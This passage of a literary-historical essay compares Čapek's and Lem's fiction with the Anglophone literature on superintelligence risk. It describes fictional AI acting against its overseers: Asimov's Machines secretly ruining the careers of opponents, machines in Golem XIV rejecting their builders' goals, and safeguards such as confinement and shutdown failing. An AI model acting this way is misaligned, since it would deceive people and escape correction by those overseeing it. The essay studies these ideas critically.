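According to Veis in *Robot the Most Famous Czech Celebrates 100 Years*, Asimov was born in Petrovichi, near the Russian-Belarusian border, and landed in New York with his family on 3 February 1923, when *R.U.R.* may still have been playing there. Asimov later called it a terribly bad play that would be immortal for one word, "robot".

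Isaac Asimov was reading science fiction by the 1930s. A University of Michigan page quotes his complaint that writers, under the influence of Frankenstein and Rossum, had only one plot, in which "robots were created and destroyed their creator". This is clear evidence that Čapek influenced an English-language writer, though mainly because Asimov was tired of that plot.

Aberystwyth University quotes Asimov's reply to that plot, which is that a robot is an artefact and people design artefacts to be safe. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have valves. His robots have the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first spelled out in a story of 1942:

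1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two.

A working First Law would have stopped Radius. It would also have stopped the Robot soldiers in the Balkans, so the governments that bought them would not have wanted it. Cooks want a valve on a pressure cooker because they have to stand next to it, but armies buy weapons to hurt other people. Asimov's analogy shows that engineers know how to make dangerous things safer, but not that customers will always pay them to do it.

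Asimov also saw problems in the Laws themselves. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great Machines manage the world economy and have extended the First Law to cover humanity as a whole. They secretly damage the careers of people who oppose them. Asimov thus imagined a benevolent economic regulator that governs in secret fourteen years before Lem's *Summa Technologiae*. Lem's version is darker because his machine's goal leaves out things people care about, whereas Asimov's heroine is content to let the Machines decide what is good for mankind.

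Lem had certainly read Asimov by 1970, when he published a monograph on science fiction that covered more than 400 writers. It is unclear whether he knew this story when he wrote *Summa*. In an essay published in English in 1971 as "Robots in Science Fiction", he said he could forgive Asimov several things but not the Laws, which gave a false picture of what was possible. He thought an intelligent machine must be able to change its own program. Professor Patch makes much the same objection to the Pentagon in *Golem XIV*.

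Vernor Vinge used Asimov's Laws in 1993 as his example of built-in rules that competition would defeat. A documented line therefore runs from *R.U.R.* to the literature on the singularity through Asimov, who was trying to get away from Čapek's plot.

### Wiener and the golem

Wiener gave a talk at MIT to introduce Čapek's play about a robot revolt. He said that automatic machines had been in their infancy when Čapek wrote, and that there was now a whole philosophy of them. He demonstrated Palomilla, a motorised cart that steered towards or away from his torch and kept driving into the curtain. He predicted that an aeroplane factory would need two dozen assembly-line robots and one human "taping expert" to tell them what to do. Nemenyi takes this to mean that Wiener's machines cannot choose their own ends, so somebody must always choose for them. If Nemenyi is right, Wiener was arguing that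 the important person is whoever writes the instructions.

In his last book on the subject, Wiener warns that the future will not be "a comfortable hammock" in which robot slaves wait on us. Domin, in Čapek's play, promises almost exactly such a life. Wiener certainly knew the play, but we can't safely infer that he got the idea from it. Aristotle had already remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, and Wiener had read Greek philosophy since childhood.

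Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) is named after the golem, the clay servant that a rabbi of Prague brings to life in Jewish legend, but it starts from other religious stories, the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. In both, God plays a game against the Devil, whom he made. The contest is pointless if God is strictly all-powerful, but if he is only very powerful, he might lose to his own creature. Wiener compares this with a checkers program that learns to beat its programmer. In this comparison, the creature only has to be better than its maker at the game they are playing, not at everything.

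Later in *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener calls the machine the modern counterpart of the Prague golem. Čapek said he had noticed only after finishing *R.U.R.* that his Robots were factory-made golems. The shared legend would explain this likeness even if neither man drew on the other. Monoskop's page on *God and Golem, Inc* lists a 1966 Russian translation called *Tvorets i robot*, "The Creator and the Robot", so Soviet readers encountered Wiener's book under a title that used Čapek's word.

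### How Lem got his books

Lem started learning about cybernetics before the Thaw, and his first books on it came from the West. In the late 1940s he worked in Kraków for the psychologist Mieczysław Choynowski, whose seminar received scientific publications from the United States and Canada and passed them on to Polish universities. Lem read Wiener's *Cybernetics* there. He did not have permission to write about cybernetics, so in his novel *The Magellanic Cloud* (1955) he hid the subject from the censors under an invented name, "mechaneuristics".

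Soviet publications later became a useful source for Lem. *Automata Studies*, the American collection that contained Ashby's proposal for an intelligence amplifier, also included papers by von Neumann and by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. It came out in both English and Russian in 1956. Lyapunov, one of the men who had just defended cybernetics in print, edited the Russian edition. Lem read Russian, so he could have used either edition. In *Summa* he discussed Shklovsky's ideas about other civilisations only two years after Shklovsky's book appeared.

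Lem could therefore draw on American, British and Soviet authors in the early 1960s. Hardly any English-speaking author could draw on him.

### Forty-nine years

| Work | First edition | First English edition | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | 1920 | 1923 | 3 |
| *War with the Newts* | 1936 | 1937 | 1 |
| *The Invincible* | 1964 | 1973 | 9 |
| *Golem XIV* (complete) | 1981 | 1984 | 3 |
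| *Summa Technologiae* | 1964 | 2013 | 49 |
| *Dialogues* | 1957 | 2021 | 64 |

Lem's fiction appeared in English fairly promptly, but the books in which he set out his arguments directly took longer. Billings, in Nautilus, gives some of the reasons. *Summa* failed in Poland, where by Lem's account it "sank without a trace". It is dense and full of digressions, and Lem had to invent names for fields that did not yet exist, such as "molectronics" (roughly molecular nanotechnology) and "ariadnology" (something like searching the web). A publisher in the 1970s could sell *Solaris* much more easily. Before Joanna Zylinska's complete 2013 translation, English readers had only the parts of *Summa* that the literary scholar Peter Swirski and a German software developer, Frank Prengel, had translated independently.

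By 2013, Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky had all published their main arguments about runaway machine intelligence, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would follow in 2014. It was too late for *Summa* to suggest the questions, so new readers naturally looked in it for what Lem had predicted.

The delay is only a partial excuse, because readers could already find some of Lem's work on artificial minds. *Summa* appeared in Russian in 1968 and in German in 1976. *Golem XIV* was available in English nine years before Vinge's essay, and it contains a self-improving machine, a failed attempt to build in loyalty and an argument about the limits of intelligence growth. In 1981 Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett included three of Lem's pieces in *The Mind's I*, a popular anthology on minds and machines.

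Few people interested in the singularity seem to have looked at Lem's work. Billings read extracts from *Summa* while covering the 2007 Singularity Summit in San Francisco, and was surprised to find the conference's topics in them. He asked people there about the book, and very few knew it or Lem. This is one journalist's impression from one event, but its audience might have been expected to know him. Yudkowsky was among the people Billings talked to, though the article doesn't record whether he had read Lem.

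### Names in passing

Some of the central English-language authors do mention Čapek. Bostrom's "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005) credits him with coining "robot" in a dark play about a workforce that destroys its creators. The standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentions *R.U.R.* in its notes on the history of robotics. Both works treat the play as the origin of a word, with no sign that their authors found an argument in it.

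Charles Rubin's *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (The New Atlantis, 2011) presents Yudkowsky as complaining about writers like Čapek. But the passage Rubin quotes, from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), refers only to "many early SF stories", so it doesn't show that Yudkowsky had read Čapek. Yudkowsky calls the machine rebellions in those stories silly because, he argues, resentment of one's masters is a product of human evolution and a machine would not have it.

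Yudkowsky's objection is strong against the genre but weaker against *R.U.R.* Although Čapek's Robots make the self-justifying speeches he mocks, they start without resentment, and some acquire it when Gall alters their physiology in an experiment. Yudkowsky could still reply that a machine has no physiology to alter.

Some recent readers want to use Lem against this literature. Konior compares *Summa* with *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which the philosopher William MacAskill likens humanity to an imprudent teenager and argues that people should act now for the benefit of distant generations. Konior objects that MacAskill treats future ethics as something people today can already know, whereas Lem thought that technology would change the morality by which people judged it. The contrast is real but overstated, because MacAskill worries at length that one generation might lock in its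 own mistaken values, which makes sense only if today's morality may be wrong.

### Lwów, Budapest, Prague

The division into East and West reflects where people published more than where they came from. Von Neumann, whose theory of self-copying machines underlies both Dneprov's crabs and much American work, grew up in Budapest. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam came from Lwów, like Lem, and took his doctorate at the polytechnic that later rejected Lem. He left for America in the 1930s. In a 1958 memorial article, he recalled von Neumann speaking to him of accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge took the term "singularity" from that article.

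Good was born in London to a Polish Jewish family called Gudak. Wiener's father came from Białystok and taught Slavic languages at Harvard. These family ties do not make the intelligence explosion an Eastern European idea, and a birthplace is not evidence of what someone has read. Ulam had left Lwów for good before Lem turned nineteen, and his arguments have little in common with Lem's.

Shklovsky's case is better evidence because his 1962 book was translated into English. The American astronomer Carl Sagan added so much to the translation, *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), that he became its co-author. Sagan marked his additions with small triangles, so readers can see who wrote what. The book made a Soviet scientist's speculations about artificial intelligent beings available in English one year after Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines.

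Researchers in the region now routinely write for readers abroad. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, leads a research group at Charles University in Prague and writes in English for an international audience. The paper's argument rests on economics, political history and cultural evolution. Although it concerns people becoming superfluous, and *R.U.R.* had its professional premiere in Prague, the argument does not depend on any connection to the city, and one co-author teaches in Toronto.

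### Would it matter?

In April 1923 a *Daily Herald* reviewer praised Čapek's play for its grief at the thought that man might perish, then asked, "Would it matter?" Two recent histories cover how people came to take that question seriously.

Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) argues that for most of history, people could imagine the end of the world but not human extinction in the modern sense. They assumed the universe was full of mind and value, so whatever perished here would exist elsewhere or come back. They had to give up that assumption to see extinction as a permanent loss.

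The ending of *R.U.R.* is old-fashioned by Moynihan's standard, because humanity dies but love reappears in two Robots, which consoles Alquist. In *The Invincible*, evolution on Regis III has had millions of years to bring intelligence back, but has produced clouds of fly-like machines instead. Lem's planet fits Moynihan's modern idea of extinction much better, although the people in the novel can return home.

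Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2023), divides Western thought on the subject into periods by the dangers people believed in. In the later nineteenth century, physics gave people reason to think that the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable. Fear that humanity might soon destroy itself spread in the 1950s with the hydrogen bomb, and future technologies such as AI became the main concern only around 2000. *R.U.R.* describes a danger of the last period but was written in a much earlier one.

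Torres's periods track what people seriously expected, and Čapek did not expect his Robots to become real, so the periods don't show that he was eighty years ahead of his time. Lem fits such a history better, because he argued in *Summa* that machines able to think and govern were possible. But he ruled out their revolt, and described a danger that a well-run country might never notice.

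## What each side lacks, and whether region explains it

The existential risk literature developed with little influence from Čapek or Lem, and it has several methods that they hardly used: estimating probabilities, counting future generations, reasoning about machine goals in general, and treating safety as an engineering problem. Lem in particular came close to some of these.

### Odds

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He gave AI one chance in ten and nuclear war one in a thousand. These are rough personal judgements, but readers can use them to compare risks. Anyone who accepts them has a reason to spend more on AI safety than on preventing nuclear war, unless money spent on preventing nuclear war does much more good.

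In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem discusses a similar estimate, which he disliked, by the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. Von Hoerner wanted to explain why nobody had detected signals from other civilisations. He guessed the chances of four endings for a civilisation: the death of all life on its planet, the death of higher life forms only, mental or physical decline, and loss of interest in science. He gave the first two a combined 65 per cent and concluded that an average civilisation lasts 6,500 years.

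Lem answered that a statistical rule has exceptions. Even if only a thousand civilisations in a galaxy with a billion inhabited planets escaped an early end, they would have had hundreds of millions of years to build things that astronomers could see. Von Hoerner's theory therefore doesn't explain the silence. Lem also thought von Hoerner had projected the anxieties of his own time onto the universe.

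That complaint could apply to Ord as well, since nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count. But *Summa* lists many possible dangers without estimating how likely they are, so it gives a government with a limited budget almost no help in choosing between them.

### Future people

Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority today. Bostrom has given a calculation that supports it. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and a billion people live on it at a time, each for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save a hundred million lives on average. The calculation assumes that future lives count as much as present ones, and that people today can affect the risk of extinction.

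Neither Čapek nor Lem argues this way. The Robots in *R.U.R.* say they are working for the next generation, but they can't reproduce, and Alquist mourns mostly for people who have already died. Lem told the literary scholar Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, in *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts* (1986), that a person can love only a few others. He called love of humanity a pure abstraction, "entirely impotent in the face of the world's dramatic problems".

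Lem may be right about love, but Bostrom's calculation doesn't depend on it. Governments pay for effective vaccination programmes that protect millions of strangers, and ministers don't have to love those people to fund them.

### Goals and safeguards

Lem comes close to the orthogonality thesis in the chapter of *Summa* on thinking machines. He compares morality with geometry, which stays consistent whether one accepts or rejects the axiom that only one parallel to a line passes through a point outside it. A society can likewise adopt the axiom that disabled infants must die, and Lem thinks that logic alone cannot refute it. If so, better reasoning would not by itself make the brain of his steel mill kinder. But Lem never developed this into a general claim about minds, and in *Golem XIV* he had several machines reject their builders' goals as they grew more intelligent.

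Lem comes closest to instrumental convergence in a passage of *Summa* that appears in *chaos and order* on Lem.pl, his official website. He writes that people choose where they want to go, but Nature determines the route. For example, someone who wants to live almost forever may have to give up the human body. Bostrom also thinks that the world determines the means to an end, but he worries about what those means do to everyone else, while Lem was thinking of what the person with the wish would have to give up.

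Kozera's Polish study of superintelligence as an existential risk, *Superinteligentne byty jako źródło egzystencjalnego zagrożenia według Nicka Bostroma* (2021), divides Bostrom's proposed safeguards into those that limit what a machine can do and those that shape its goals. Most of these safeguards have a rough counterpart in Čapek or Lem.

| Bostrom's proposal | Nearest attempt in Čapek or Lem | What goes wrong |
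|---|---|---|
| Confine the machine | The powers keep their weapons on the Moon | Tichy brings the dust home in his spacesuit |
| Limit its intellect | Young Rossum leaves out whatever work doesn't require | Gall later adds pain and irritability |
| Shut it down if it behaves suspiciously | The company crushes faulty Robots | Helena has Radius spared |
| Give it a fixed goal or rules | The Pentagon builds in loyalty | The machines question it |
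| Start from a mind with human motives | Gall makes some Robots more human | They want to rule |
| Have it work out what people would want after long thought | None | |

Bostrom favours the last proposal, which he calls indirect normativity. Kozera doubts it because nobody can be confident how a superintelligence would carry out such a task. The objection is fair, since the machine would already need the goal of doing the task properly, and giving it that goal is a large part of the original problem.

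Čapek and Lem imagined many safeguards, but each one fails and the plot moves on. An engineer would ask why it failed, repair it and test it again on a weaker machine. Lem comes closest to this in *Summa*, where he wants scientists to experiment with black boxes before anyone relies on them. Neither writer had capable machines to test, and a safeguard that worked would have left a play with little plot.

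### What the standard argument leaves in the background

Ownership plays little part in the standard takeover argument, because a machine that nobody can correct would endanger its owner too. This makes the argument more general, but one of its premises, that builders will probably fail to give the machine the goals they intended, depends partly on how much time and money the owners allow for safety. Bondy's shareholders voted for cheap labour and a dividend, and the Soviet authors blamed ownership for nearly everything.

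Bostrom's example of an inhuman goal is calculating the digits of pi. Kozera points out in a footnote that some person must have wanted to know them, and wonders whether the goal is really so inhuman.

English-language writers also wrote about labour. In 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, warning that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment. Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) describes a country where managers and engineers run the factories and most other people have nothing useful to do.

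Čapek and Lem also wrote a great deal about officials. Committees pass nineteen paragraphs on Newt labour, forbid heavy weapons that they can't inspect, and watch the borders of lunar sectors without looking inside. Most of these officials have the wrong information or can't act on what they know, but they are neither stupid nor wicked. In Bostrom's typical scenario, fewer layers of bureaucracy separate the development team from its machine.

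The English writer E. M. Forster had described the same weakness in 1909. In "The Machine Stops", people who live underground report faults to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, until they learn that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complicated and react so quickly that serious accidents will happen even when the operators are competent. Lem had made a similar point about missile systems in 1983.

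Changing values pose a different problem, because people may stop seeing the loss as a loss. Konior takes an example from the sociologist Max Weber. Early Protestants saved money because they disapproved of luxury, and their savings paid for investment that eventually produced a consumer economy that would have appalled them. Nobody had planned this or talked them out of their beliefs. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is an obvious English-language exception, although Huxley's people love their condition because a government trains them to, while the contentment of Lem's people is a side effect of the regulator.

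Finally, Čapek spreads the guilt. Alquist accuses everyone in the room, and Bondy's doorman, Povondra, blames himself for opening a door. The standard argument explains how a catastrophe could happen but mostly does not address who would be to blame. In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for it. Čapek's answer is that all of them are responsible. But if everyone is guilty, Bondy can feel no guiltier than Povondra, even though he, unlike Povondra, could have stopped the trade in Newts at an early shareholders' meeting.

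### Konior's existential technologies

The media theorist Bogna Konior has developed Lem's interest in changing values into a theory. In the 2025 essay *Existential Technologies*, Konior calls a technology *functional* if people use it mainly to help or harm one another. Medicines, weapons, transport and power stations are functional, and people can usually tell whether a particular use of them is good. An *existential* technology changes what people are or how they know the world. Konior's main example is language, which transformed memory, thought and the sense of self. It is hard to see how anyone could have judged in advance whether language would be good.

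Konior expects two further kinds of technology. "Gnostic" technologies, named after Lem's gnostic machine, produce knowledge that people may not understand. "Anthropoforming" ones alter bodies, reproduction and identity. For instance, if doctors could make eggs and sperm from skin cells, a child could have one genetic parent or four. Lem imagined machines that match couples over centuries to produce the next model of human being.

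The theory is based on one remark in *Summa*. Lem wonders whether people might one day control the Sun, and adds that so far their capacity for good and evil has grown but their stature has not. Konior takes this to mean that some technologies could make people nobler without being plainly good or bad. Lem never returned to the idea, as Konior acknowledges, so the theory is more hers than his.

The distinction is also hard to use. Konior says that people may be able to identify an existential technology only in retrospect, perhaps after thousands of years, and that the same technology can also be functional. A government deciding whether to permit gene editing would learn little from it. Konior advises people to accept a certain fatalism but keep "pushing toward alienation, artificiality, the unknown, and the inhuman". But people who can't tell whether a change will be good have no more reason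 to push for it than to wait, and if they can't reverse it, waiting seems wiser.

### An antidote to longtermism?

Konior offers Lem, and perhaps the whole intellectual legacy of Eastern Europe, as an antidote to longtermism. She argues that whatever lives on Earth in 500 million years may still value efficiency and survival but will probably not share present-day ethics. Longtermists can reply that uncertainty about future values is a reason to keep options open. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, considering what kind of future it wants. Until then, it should avoid irreversible steps.

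This reply depends on how well a later generation can judge the technology, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −10, and nobody can undo its adoption. Adopting it now is worth 0 on average. If people wait and a later generation can tell which case it is in, it will adopt the technology only if it is good, so waiting is worth 5 on average. If that generation is right only three times in four, waiting is worth 2.5. If it does no better than a coin toss, waiting is worth 0.

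Much of the dispute is about how good that later judgement would be. Longtermists hope that people will learn more about ethics, as they have arguably done about slavery. Lem's view that no morality stands outside history suggests that each generation may come to approve of the technology it grew up with. If he is right, there may be no correct answer for later generations to find. But the lack of a correct answer would count just as much against Konior's advice to push ahead.

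Lem feared that success in one field would crowd out better opportunities, so he wanted civilisation to have "the freedom for strategic development maneuvers", in a passage of *Summa* that Konior quotes. Csicsery-Ronay, in *Editorial Introduction* (1986), draws a related conclusion from two of Lem's later essays, that people have to imagine as wide a range of plausible futures as they can if they are to keep some control over technology. Lem is a good corrective to confident forecasts, but in wanting to keep options open he is nearer to Ord than to Konior.

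### Occupied countries and empires

Konior explains Lem's outlook partly by region. In much of Eastern Europe, modernisation came with occupying powers, which treated the territories they seized as laboratories and changed them extremely fast. People there could experience technology as "a logic coming from without". Konior thinks many of the region's intellectuals came to see it as indifferent to human wishes and ideologies, rather than rejecting it as thinkers in many former colonies did. She doesn't think this view of technology is true only for Eastern Europeans. In her account, they noticed it earlier because they went through such upheavals first, and others will notice it when they go through similar ones.

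Csicsery-Ronay's *Lem, Central Europe, and the Genre of Technological Empire* (2006) starts from science fiction as a genre. According to *Solaris #5* (2025), a blog post that summarises the chapter, its thesis is that science fiction grew out of European imperialism and its dream of one technological order for the whole world. Lem wrote in a country that lay between two such empires and controlled neither, so his heroes rarely have real power. Csicsery-Ronay also links Lem's mixture of fables and abstract theory, with little about concrete politics, to a culture that watches empires compete from close by. In *Solaris*, the ocean invades nobody and the scientists who study it can't master it.

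This describes Tichy very well, and also Rohan, who arrives with antimatter weapons and achieves nothing with them. It doesn't describe Čapek's Domin and Bondy, who run worldwide businesses and whose decisions drive the plots. Majewski also offers a simpler explanation for the lack of politics in *Summa*, which is that Lem had to get the book past a censor.

### Testing the regional explanation

The category "Eastern Europe" is in doubt. Csicsery-Ronay, in *Science Fiction and Empire*, lists Russia with the United States and Britain among the dominant science fiction cultures, all of which had attempted imperialist projects. That puts Dneprov on the opposite side from Lem. The Czech novelist Milan Kundera drew a similar line in The New York Review of Books, associating Central Europe with the greatest variety in the smallest space and Russia with the least variety in the largest space. Kundera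 counts the Ukrainians among the nations that Russia wanted to absorb, but Vladko made his career in Soviet literature. In 2023 Konior observed that people had argued for at least two centuries about whether Poland belongs to the East or the West. Konior preferred to treat Lem as a theorist of technology rather than as an example of his region.

Soviet optimism is a second difficulty for the regional explanation. Konior contrasts Lem with official Soviet thought, which pictured people as captains steering a ship called History through the waters of Nature. But Soviet citizens had also lived through revolution, famine, invasion and rapid industrialisation. If living through such upheavals teaches people that they don't control technology, Soviet authors should have learned it too. Perhaps some did but could not publish it, so the optimism in their published work is weak evidence of what they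 believed.

Čapek fits the thesis only in part. He grew up under Austrian rule, but he wrote *R.U.R.* in an independent democracy. In the play, customers all over the world order the Robots, and nobody forces them to. Kołakowski is a different kind of counterexample. Like Lem, he lived through the German occupation of Poland, but he thought Lem trusted technology far too much.

Writers outside Eastern Europe reached similar conclusions. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that the search for the most efficient method had spread to every part of life and now developed regardless of what people wanted. In 1956 the German philosopher Günther Anders described a widening gap between what people can make and what they can imagine, with the atomic bomb as the clearest case. Someone can help build a bomb that will kill a million people without being able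 to picture a million deaths.

A defender of Konior could answer that Ellul lost his teaching post under the Vichy regime during the occupation of France, and that Anders had fled the Nazis. On this view, people come to the idea because events have overpowered them, wherever that happened. This is more plausible than an explanation by region, and it fits Lem, but it doesn't fit Butler or Forster. Butler was a settler in New Zealand, on the side doing the occupying, and Forster had lived under no foreign ruler when he wrote "The Machine Stops". Powerlessness may make the idea easier to see, but both men reached it without that experience.

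Lem's own account of his sources gives the regional thesis little support. When Csicsery-Ronay asked him in the interview about an Eastern European tradition of Kafka, Čapek and Dostoevsky, Lem said he had roots in science and philosophy as well as literature, and could not say which authors he owed most to. He had read Čapek as a teenager and admired his originality, but called him "a very Czech writer", moderate, humorous and rather phlegmatic, which in his opinion Poles are not. He named the English novelist Olaf Stapledon as one of the few authors who had opened his eyes. He also valued the German pessimist Schopenhauer, and *Futurologie und Pessimismus* (Gräfrath, 2003) places him among Schopenhauer's followers. Authors can be poor judges of their influences, though, and Lem warned in the interview that his answers might mislead.

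He was clearer about why people fail to control technology. In a world without hostile camps, he said, they could in theory tame it, but distrust makes each side do everything it can to avoid falling behind. He stressed that the cause lay in world politics, not in science. This is hard to reconcile with Konior's view of technology as an inhuman force that exceeds anyone's politics. It is much closer to Vinge's argument about competition, and to the reason nobody listened to X in *War with the Newts*.

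Region helps explain these books' settings, what the censors kept out of them, and probably how easily Lem imagined people at the mercy of decisions made far away. It explains their arguments less well, since Butler and Forster had already made some of the same ones.

The region also does not determine how its philosophers approach AI today. Kozera follows Bostrom almost throughout and cites Lem only on why forecasts fail. In the same year, Krzanowski and Polak, who teach in Kraków, start from Lem instead, though they list Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among their references.
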